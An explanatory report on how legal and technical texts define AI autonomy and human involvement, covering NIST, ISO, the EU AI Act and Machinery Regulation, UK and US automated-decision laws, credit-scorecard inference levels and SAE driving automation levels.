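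Some US states have passed laws that offer legal protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and followed the NIST framework or a comparable one, but legislators replaced the act before its main duties took effect.

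These provisions give legal weight to NIST's advice on managing risk, not to its definition of an AI system. Texas has its own definition, which doesn't mention autonomy, so a company cannot use NIST's definition, or the ISO entry it is based on, to argue that the law doesn't apply.

### Revisions in progress

The 2022 ISO wording is still current, though the British standards body lists the ISO/IEC text as "Current, Under Review". Voting on a draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), closed in November 2025, and its European publication is due in March 2027. The draft does not change the entry for autonomy or the later clause on autonomy, heteronomy and automation. It adds terms for generative AI, such as "large language model" and "prompt", and a passage on AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems in line with human values and expectations.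 A second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, was at an early stage when the committee registered it in October 2025.

NIST is also revising its framework. In July 2025 the White House asked it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns autonomy. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, uses the administration's new name for AI but keeps the framework's old title. NIST could use the revision to replace "autonomy" with "automation", or to explain which meaning it intends. Changes to the generative AI profile could also have legal effects, because the Texas law refers to the profile's most recent version. NIST can therefore change what earns a company protection in Texas without a vote in the state legislature.

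## Autonomy as learning from experience

Russell and Norvig's textbook calls a machine autonomous if its behaviour comes mostly from experience, even if it pursues only the goals people gave it. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the idea with two insects that lack this autonomy. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and makes the same plugging movements without it. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to check the burrow before bringing the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times without changing her plan.

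Nobody supervises either insect, so both are highly autonomous if autonomy means independence. They have hardly any autonomy if it means learning from experience, because their plan came from evolution and they cannot learn that it is failing. The tumour detector, by contrast, has little independence because a radiologist reviews its every flag, but it is highly autonomous in the learning sense.

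Russell and Norvig, who were advising engineers, regard autonomy as a virtue because learning lets an agent make up for its designer's mistakes. They do not recommend complete autonomy from the start, because an agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act at random. The designer should supply some knowledge, and the agent can gradually rely more on experience. Lawmakers who use the same idea of autonomy tend to treat learning as a source of risk.

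### Learning before release and learning in use

The textbook's vacuum cleaner learns in the rooms it cleans, but most commercial systems don't learn while in use. According to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, the great majority of machine-learning models adjust their parameters (the numbers that determine their output) only during training. A small subset keep learning afterwards.

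It is debatable whether a frozen model is autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense. If training counts as the model's own experience, a frozen tumour detector is highly autonomous. But engineers chose the scans, ran the training and installed the result, so the detector could also resemble the beetle, whose behaviour was built in by evolution. The textbook compares an agent's initial knowledge to an animal's built-in reflexes.

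Official texts have three similar terms for learning, and they differ on exactly this point.

| Term | Where it appears | Does a frozen model count? | Does a model that learns in use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | EU AI Act | No | Yes |
| Adaptivity | UK white paper of 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-evolving behaviour | EU Machinery Regulation | Disputed | Yes |

Adaptiveness is optional in the AI Act, so the definition covers both a music recommender that keeps learning and a spam filter that no longer learns. Learning before release matters more to the Act's scope than learning afterwards, because it is one way to meet the inference test. The European Commission explains that a system need not show every element of the definition during both development and use, so a model that did all its learning before release can qualify.

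### The UK's two defining features

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, that defined AI by its "adaptivity" and "autonomy". The government chose these characteristics because they cause problems that existing regulation may handle badly. Adaptivity can make it hard to explain the intent or logic behind an outcome, because the system works from patterns that people often cannot easily see. Autonomy can make it unclear who is responsible for an outcome.

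Adaptivity in the white paper covers systems that developers train "once or continually". In one case study, the government describes a program that generates images from text as adaptive because it learned from online content, and as autonomous because it produces pictures without ongoing oversight from the user. Such a program would be adaptive in the UK sense even if its developers stopped training it before release, but it would then have no adaptiveness in the AI Act's sense.

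The white paper is less clear about whether AI must have both features. The government wrote that AI systems "are 'trained'", but that only "some" can make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control. On a close reading, AI systems must therefore be trained, while autonomy only describes some of them. Elsewhere the government referred to technologies that are "autonomous and adaptive", as if both were required. If training is necessary, an expert system whose rules specialists wrote by hand would not be AI in the UK, although the OECD and the European Commission both accept that such systems can be AI.

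This looseness was partly deliberate. The government planned no blanket rules for particular technologies, so it saw no need for a rigid legal definition that might soon be out of date. Instead, existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and safety, to uses of AI in their own fields. They would do this at their own discretion at first, but the government expected to give them a statutory duty to have regard to the principles when parliamentary time allowed.

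Under this arrangement, a medicines regulator and a banking regulator could disagree about whether the same model is adaptive. The government promised to monitor regulators' interpretations and help align them. A disagreement would do limited harm while the principles were discretionary, but a company facing a penalty would need a firmer answer. The white paper cannot provide one because it is a policy document and is not legally binding by itself.

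### Self-evolving safety functions in machinery

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding, who has to check a product can depend on whether its safety functions learn. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machines such as industrial robots and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the strictest assessment for six categories of product, two of which concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

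The rule applies only if the learned behaviour also performs a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. A robot arm that learns better ways to grip a cup is therefore not in either category, but a camera that has learned to recognise people and stops the arm when somebody comes near could be. When such a system is part of a larger machine, the stricter procedure applies only to that system. The Regulation usually wouldn't cover the textbook's vacuum cleaner, because it excludes most household appliances.

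According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products, for the six strictest categories. For a second, less strict list, the manufacturer can declare compliance itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

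That second list includes devices that detect the presence of people. Suppose a metal press has a light curtain, which stops the press whenever a hand breaks a beam. The curtain's manufacturer may be able to certify it without outside help. If a camera with self-evolving behaviour does the same job, a notified body has to assess it. Both devices stop the press without human approval, so they are equally independent of people, and the only difference is that the camera learns.

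The Regulation's rules for adding categories suggest why. A category belongs on the strictest list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Engineers know how to calculate whether a light curtain will stop a press in time, but they have less experience predicting when a camera system that uses machine learning will fail to detect a hand.

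The Regulation also refers to autonomy when it requires manufacturers to assess risks. A manufacturer must include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour that results from a design with "varying levels of autonomy". The last phrase comes from the AI Act, but the Regulation ties it to behaviour that changes over a machine's life. This is much closer to autonomy as learning from experience than anything in the Act's own definition. Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

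### What counts as self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek argues that the term covers frozen models, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains after training stops. Unlike a conventional safety device, a frozen network that monitors a machine for faults still responds to patterns that were not in its training data. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading, since it sells AI assurance services and such a reading would create more work for testing companies.

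The wording counts somewhat against Intertek's broad reading. If every trained model is self-evolving, "self-evolving behaviour" adds nothing to "machine learning approaches". The duty to foresee hazards from an "intended evolution" during the machine's lifecycle also fits a system that changes after sale better than one that never does. But the narrow reading, which covers only systems that learn in use, would leave the two categories almost empty because few systems do so. The conditions for the strictest list also fit frozen networks well. Since the text tends to support the narrow reading but its purpose tends to support the broad one, a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body for a frozen model as well.

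The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that could help. On 5 November 2026, its expert group approved four chapters on subjects such as vibration and cybersecurity, but not the draft on AI safety functions. The guide's editorial group had not yet fully approved that draft in October, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a company that sells compliance software.

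The answer matters more since the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The final text, which the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, also changes the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the amendments exclude machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. The Commission must instead write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. In principle, manufacturers will then need one assessment per machine instead of two.

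In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-supported emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the brake never engages. Nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record.

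The delay alone is a weak objection, since the AI Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products also do not start until August 2028. The uncertainty about what the Commission will write is a stronger objection. The system in the forklift example does not have to learn in use. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, a braking system that uses one would fall outside the two categories for learned safety functions, and its manufacturer might be able to self-certify it.

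### Five levels of learning from data

Similarly, the AI Act does not specify how much learning amounts to inference. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) proposes a scale for answering this, which grades a system by how far data, rather than people, shaped the way it turns inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
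|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole rule | A hard-coded rule |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options the system uses | A regression whose software picks the useful variables from a list |
| 3a | The structure of the rule, in a form people can write down | A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions |
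| 3b | A structure that exists only as similarities between cases | A program that treats a new case like the most similar past ones |
| 4 | The features the system looks for, as well as the rule | A deep neural network, including a large language model |

Poretschkin and Naeven also argue that Russell and Norvig's concept of autonomy closely resembles what the AI Act calls inference, because both depend on what a system derives from data. They describe the Act's own concept of autonomy as "more reminiscent of automation" and say that conventional software can satisfy it, an objection Linklaters also makes.

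### Two scorecards from the same records

To try out the scale, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards. A scorecard gives a loan applicant points for facts such as income and past late payments, and the total indicates how likely the applicant is to repay. Both cards came from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, some of whom had fallen more than 90 days behind on a debt. They discarded age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, used 70% of the records to build the cards, and tested the cards on the rest.

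Either way, the work had three steps: dividing each variable into bands, choosing which variables to use, and running a logistic regression to set the points. Both cards also followed the same conventions. For example, each band had to contain at least 5% of borrowers, and, with a few exceptions, risk had to rise or fall steadily from one band to the next.

For the first card, software did the first two steps. A decision tree found the cut-offs that best separated borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't. A second procedure added variables one at a time, starting with the most useful, and stopped when another would have improved the card's performance by less than 0.002. For the second card, Poretschkin and Naeven studied tables of default rates, set the cut-offs themselves and kept the variables that passed a standard threshold for predictive value.

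The automated and manual cards look much alike. A borrower with two or more payments between 30 and 59 days late loses 28 points on the automated card and 29 on the manual one. The most visible difference in style is in income, where the automated card has eight bands with edges such as 4,621.5 and the manual card has five with edges such as 5,000.

The two cards were also almost equally accurate. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a card ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect card 1. The automated card scored 0.8517 and the manual card 0.8502, a difference of about 15 pairs in every 10,000. Fewer than 7% of borrowers in the training data defaulted, and AUROC can make a card look better than it is when defaults are that rare. Average precision is better suited to rare events, and on that measure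 the automated card scored 0.3737 and the manual card 0.3602, a wider but still modest gap.

Their legal positions may be very different. The decision tree puts the automated card at level 3a, because Poretschkin and Naeven give the whole system the level of its highest-level step. The manual card is at level 1, because only the numbers in its regression were derived from data. Poretschkin and Naeven consider level 3 clearly sufficient for inference, whereas the Commission's guidelines can be read as excluding level 1. On that reading, a lender using the automated card would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for credit scoring and a lender using the manual card would not, though both might refuse the same applicant for nearly the same reasons.

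An inspector could not tell this from the last step alone, because it is logistic regression in both cases. The decision tree is not an AI system by itself either, because income bands are not a prediction about anyone. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore argue that one has to examine the whole workflow. Human intervention during development can also change the result. The card stays at level 3a if an analyst merges two of the software's bands, but if the analyst replaces them all with new ones, that step no longer counts as inference.

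A lender can therefore avoid the Act by paying analysts to set cut-offs by hand, and it would lose very little accuracy, at least on these data. The applicant gains no obvious protection. Human involvement in building the scorecard is also different from human oversight of its use, since either scorecard could reject people without anyone overseeing the decisions.

The two methods also differ less than the levels suggest. When Poretschkin and Naeven set the manual cut-offs, they adjusted them repeatedly to increase a statistical measure of predictive value, which is rather similar to what a program does when it optimises such a measure. They classify this method as level 0 because people chose the cut-offs, but the data guided those choices throughout.

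The boundary between levels 2 and 3a is also unclear. Poretschkin and Naeven would not say that software constructs a structure if it may place one or two cut-offs at whole numbers between 0 and 100, because people could list the options in advance. Seven cut-offs allow about 15 billion combinations, so in practice the data determine the result. Poretschkin and Naeven give no number at which selection becomes construction.

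The difference in legal status depends on a disputed reading of the guidelines. Poretschkin and Naeven describe another reading, in which fitting a formula's numbers to data already counts as deriving a model from data. Level 1 would then be enough, and the Act would cover both cards. A compromise text from the Council gives this reading some support, because it listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. However, the final Act has no such list, so a lender could argue that lawmakers could have named the method but dropped it.

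The near-equal accuracy also comes from one small example. The dataset had ten variables, while a lender may start with hundreds, where automation could have a larger advantage. That wouldn't change how the cards are classified, but it would change how much accuracy a lender would lose by avoiding the Act. The scale also leaves out systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, which the Act can cover even if they don't learn from data.

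### Whether freezing a model makes it safer

Both scorecards are frozen, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list regardless. This fits the objection that a frozen model can be as hazardous as one that keeps learning. Freezing a neural network does not make its patterns easier to understand. Ståhl and Romani's forklift could fail to recognise a person on its first day at work, even if its parameters never change.

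Freezing a model can also create a hazard. If a lender trains a model during a boom and then freezes it, the model will keep applying patterns from the boom in a recession, much as the beetle keeps plugging its nest even when the ball is gone. A model that learned from recent defaults might correct itself.

Against this is the OECD's point that learning in use can invalidate an earlier assurance of safety. If the forklift's camera doesn't learn in use, it should give the same results on the same test pictures in June as in January, and an inspector needs to worry only about changes in the warehouse. Intertek accepts that continuous learning brings extra problems, including "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while acquiring a new one. For example, a camera that adapts to the night shift might get worse at recognising people in daylight.

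This is a good reason to impose an extra duty for systems that learn in use, but not to exempt frozen ones, whose first test may have missed something. The Machinery Regulation imposes such a duty by requiring an assessment of a machine's intended evolution. The duty is limited because a manufacturer can assess only the changes it foresees, and learning is most useful where the designer could not foresee what the machine would need to know.

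Manufacturers can avoid part of the problem by training a copy of the model on new data, testing it and releasing it as an update. Each version does not change while people use it, although the product as a whole keeps learning. The AI Act's "adaptiveness" probably does not cover this if engineers control every update. It is less clear whether the term covers software that retrains, tests and replaces the model every night without them.

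## Laws that ask how much a person contributed to the decision

Some laws regulate *automated decisions*, meaning decisions about a person made with no human involvement, or too little to count. These laws apply regardless of how a program was built or what it could do alone, because an applicant rejected by a credit scorecard may not care whether the scorecard counts as AI.

The reasoning behind these laws is that an applicant rejected by a bank needs somebody who can notice a mistake and change the result. Whether the applicant had such a person depends on how the bank handled that application. These laws therefore use autonomy in roughly the sense of independence, but they apply it to a decision and not to a machine.

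Such a law has to specify how much human involvement is enough. Whether it applies depends on facts that usually only the organisation making the decision knows, and that organisation often benefits if the law doesn't apply.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (reproduced in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). The article doesn't mention AI. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

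A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Human involvement can therefore take a case out of Article 22 altogether if it comes before the decision, and it is one of the safeguards afterwards.

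Article 22 does not specify what a reviewer has to do. If "solely" is read literally, a company could avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every rejection, because the automated processing would no longer be the only step. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", which leaves open whether a click is an intervention.

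### A credit score can be the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this way of avoiding the law harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

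If that argument had succeeded, the woman could not have obtained a full explanation from anyone. Under the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have had to provide it because, on that argument, it had made no decision, and the lender could not have provided it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU pointed out this gap.

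The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would create a "risk of circumventing" Article 22, and that in this case a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it.

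Suppose the bank now has an employee sign every refusal. An automated decision has still been made before the employee signs, because SCHUFA's software calculated the score without anyone considering the applicant individually. The signature might take the refusal outside Article 22 if the refusal were the only decision. To change the score's status as a decision, the bank would have to rely less on it, and adding signatures doesn't do that if staff still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

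The ruling has two weaknesses as a general test. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a lender that follows the score in 70% of cases cannot be sure whether it meets the test. SCHUFA's legal position also depends on its customers' behaviour. The same score could count as a decision or merely as information, depending on how heavily a bank relies on it, and SCHUFA may not know how heavily each bank does.

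It is also less certain how the ruling applies when one company both calculates the score and uses it. The CJEU referred to circumstances involving three parties: the applicant, the lender and the scoring company. An employer that scores applicants with its own software can explain the score, so the gap in the SCHUFA case does not arise. Circumvention is still a concern, however, because an employee could sign off the employer's rejections as easily as a bank employee could sign off the bank's.

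The ruling also does not ban credit scoring, because a scoring company can still rely on one of the three exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about the national law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scores, since that law regulates how companies use a score but not how they produce one.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus on data protection, which is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, said the proposal would weaken Article 22 and reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change. The national governments agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member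 states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing text of Article 22 applies for now.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the United Kingdom

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If a loan refusal is based almost entirely on a credit score, that counts against the claim that an employee was meaningfully involved.

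The new test is broader than the literal meaning of "solely", because token human approval no longer takes a decision outside the rule. But the rule is now less strict. For most personal data, an organisation can make solely automated decisions without fitting into one of the old exceptions, provided it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. These changes could reduce the incentive to fake a human review, since admitting that a decision is automated now brings fewer restrictions than before.

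The act doesn't list what a reviewer must do. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) advises that review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. An employee's review of a benefit refusal would not be timely if it came a month after the payments stopped, however careful it was. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, which could make the test stricter or looser.

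The UK has a looser test for its intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would apparently fall outside the rule if an officer could have stopped it but never looked at it. An unused opportunity should not be enough for a bank or an employer, because the test for them is whether a person was meaningfully involved.

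### California's three requirements for a reviewer

California's privacy agency has written the most specific description of a human reviewer. Its rules for businesses cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. The second phrase means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three requirements:

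- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A recruiter who doesn't know what a score of 64 measures fails the first requirement. One who approves 200 rejections in an hour almost certainly fails the second. An assistant who studies every application but cannot reverse a rejection fails the third.

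The agency narrowed its definition in May 2025 after broad criticism of an earlier draft. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the agency also dropped duties that would have applied to businesses solely for profiling people for behavioural advertising. The final rules give people the right to opt out of the technology in certain contexts and to learn how a business used it in significant decisions about them.

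According to an article in the National Law Review, businesses can use such technology and avoid these compliance duties as long as there is enough human involvement. A business that trains its reviewers, gives them time and lets them overrule the software has done much of what the rules are meant to encourage, so avoiding the duties this way isn't necessarily evasion. But an inspector can check training records and job descriptions more easily than whether a reviewer thought about a particular application.

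### New York City's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish the results and to notify candidates. The law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July that year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

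The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. *Null Compliance* (2024) sets out the city's rules, under which a tool qualifies if an employer relies solely on its score, ranking or other simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including a person's judgement.

The second route can depend on very small differences. The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 34% of the weight and gives experience and qualifications 33% each. If the employer instead gives the score 33% and experience 34%, the law doesn't apply, though almost every applicant would get the same result. Most recruiters don't put numbers on their impressions, so an outsider would find it hard to prove which criterion mattered most.

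The four laws can give different answers about the same recruiter. In the table, an employer uses a machine-learning tool to score job applicants.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR Article 22 | UK act | California privacy rules | New York City law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because software rejects everyone below a cut-off | Applies | Applies | Apply | Applies |
| Approves the rejections without opening the applications | Probably applies | Applies | Apply | Applies |
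| Studies each application and can overrule the score, but gives it the most weight | Unclear after SCHUFA | Probably does not apply | Do not apply | Applies |
| Studies each application and gives the score no more weight than experience | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply | Does not apply |

The recruiter's involvement can also differ between applicants. If a tool ranks 1,000 people and a recruiter carefully studies only the top 50, the tool alone has rejected the other 950. An employer that describes this process as "human-led" may be wrong about most of its applicants.

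### What the New York studies can prove

*Null Compliance* investigated how employers responded to the New York law. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job postings of 391 employers for bias audits and notices, as a determined applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers checked the findings and contacted employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

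The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping a bad result private. Some employers may have posted the report where the students couldn't find it, or sent notices only to people who applied. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are in breach, a problem the researchers call "null compliance."

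Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law can cover a tool that is not the sole basis for a decision.

This shows that employers use their freedom to interpret the law's scope, but not that they abuse it. Some of the 23 may have had no hiring tool, and the few employers that answered may differ from the rest. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

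The published audits may also show better results than the unpublished ones. Only nine of their 386 measurements fell below 0.8, meaning that one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, a common warning level in American discrimination law. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result might reasonably prefer to risk a city fine rather than publish evidence that could be used to sue it for discrimination.

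A New York State Comptroller audit covered enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

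Both reviews covered the same companies, so differences between employers cannot explain the gap. The department's single finding was therefore poor evidence that companies were complying. But the 17 were only potential violations, and the 32 companies may not be typical of the city. The audit is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of employers using the definition to avoid the law. The two problems reinforce each other, because an employer risks little by reading the law in its own favor if nobody is likely to check.

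### California's empty inventory

California requires its state agencies to report "high-risk automated decision systems" every year, under a different law from its privacy rules for businesses. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department contacted 204 agencies for the first inventory, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

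KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) explains why that was surprising. The prison service had used COMPAS, a program that assesses people in prison, for at least a decade. The state's employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and a fraud detection tool for unemployment claims. It also lists one in development and one that a university had abandoned. The department surveyed 182 agencies this time and interviewed those that reported systems. Some of the six had been in use for years, so the first inventory was wrong.

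The law covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions. In an example from the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, AI recommends approving or denying benefits and state employees rely on the recommendation. An agency must report this system even though people make the decisions. The empty inventory is therefore weak support for the argument, which critics of human-involvement tests might make, that agencies avoided reporting by pointing to their staff. The agencies may have misread the definition, overlooked old software or preferred not to report it, and the inventory alone is not enough to determine which.

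The inventory shows that a broad definition achieves little if organisations classify themselves and nobody questions their answers. The second survey also shows that officials can reintroduce a test of human involvement through the questions they ask. The department asked whether a system's output led to immediate decisions or fed into a more comprehensive review. That question might have excluded the unemployment tool, because staff review all its output, but the tool stayed on the list.

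Some of the listed systems also show why a reviewer's formal authority can be a poor measure of influence. Parole agents can override one tool's recommendations but must justify doing so, which gives a busy agent a reason to agree with the software even in a doubtful case. Another system gives people in prison a risk score from 1 to 5, based on facts such as age, gender and criminal record. Anyone who scores 5 is excluded from certain community reentry programmes, and the prison service cannot change the score.

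### Protection whatever the technology

The best argument for these laws is that they can protect people from software that no definition of AI would cover. Suppose a benefits office writes a program that stops payments whenever a claimant's recorded income exceeds a limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, the program would probably not be AI, because it follows a fixed rule that people wrote. A claimant could still lose the rent money if somebody typed an extra zero in the income record. Article 22 can apply to this decision because the article depends on whether a person was involved, not on how the program works.

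Likewise, one of the two credit scorecards that Poretschkin and Naeven built may be an AI system and the other not, but a lender that uses either to refuse people automatically is making solely automated decisions. California's privacy rules are similarly broad. According to another article in the National Law Review, they can cover basic rule-based scoring, and even calculators and spreadsheets, if these replace human decision-making.

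Some laws in this group lack this advantage. New York City's law covers only tools that use techniques such as machine learning or statistical modelling, and California's inventory has a similar limit. One California agency concluded that its funding portal was not a high-risk system, partly because the portal used no machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. An employer in New York could likewise argue that the city's law doesn't cover a simple points formula, even if the formula rejects applicants without human review.

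Defenders can also argue that opting out is part of the law's purpose. *Null Compliance* accepts that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on automated tools, and one employer said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. If a recruiter really reads every application, the applicant has received what the law was meant to secure, so the exemption is a loophole only when the recruiter's involvement is a pretence.

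Even a person who sincerely reviews a biased score may not correct it. A recruiter who sees "31 out of 100" beside a name may read the application less generously, without knowing that the tool gives lower scores to people who took a career break. Under New York City's law, the employer could avoid the bias audit by giving the score slightly less weight, although the audit might have revealed the problem.

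*Null Compliance* therefore proposes defining the law's scope by a tool's purpose. The law would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer built it or claims to use it. Employers would lose their main way to avoid the law, and applicants would have the same protection wherever the tool was used. The drawback is that an employer that barely considers the score would need the same audit as one that follows it without question, so the law would no longer reward careful review.

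The AI Act already comes close to this for hiring, because a tool that profiles applicants can never qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption for systems with little influence on decisions. But the tool must first meet the Act's definition of AI. A points formula in a spreadsheet probably would not, although the proposal for New York would cover it.

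## Vehicles and weapons, where autonomy is tied to one task

Laws on vehicles and weapons use the task-bound meaning of autonomy, in which a machine is autonomous if it does one named task, such as driving or selecting a target, without a person taking part. Laws on automated decisions can apply to any task that ends in a decision about a person, such as hiring or lending. Whoever drafts a vehicle or weapons law has to decide what the task includes and what a person must do to count as taking part in it.

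### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades driving features from 0 to 5. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote the scale with ISO. The scale covers the driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
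|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn the driver or brake in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, in certain conditions | System | A person, usually when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving, in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a typical driver could manage | System | System |

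The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for the law. A level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to keep watching. At level 3 the person can look away, but must take over when the system signals a takeover or when a part such as the suspension obviously fails.

A higher level doesn't always mean more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable software. Automatic emergency braking acts without anyone's approval, but the scale excludes it because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

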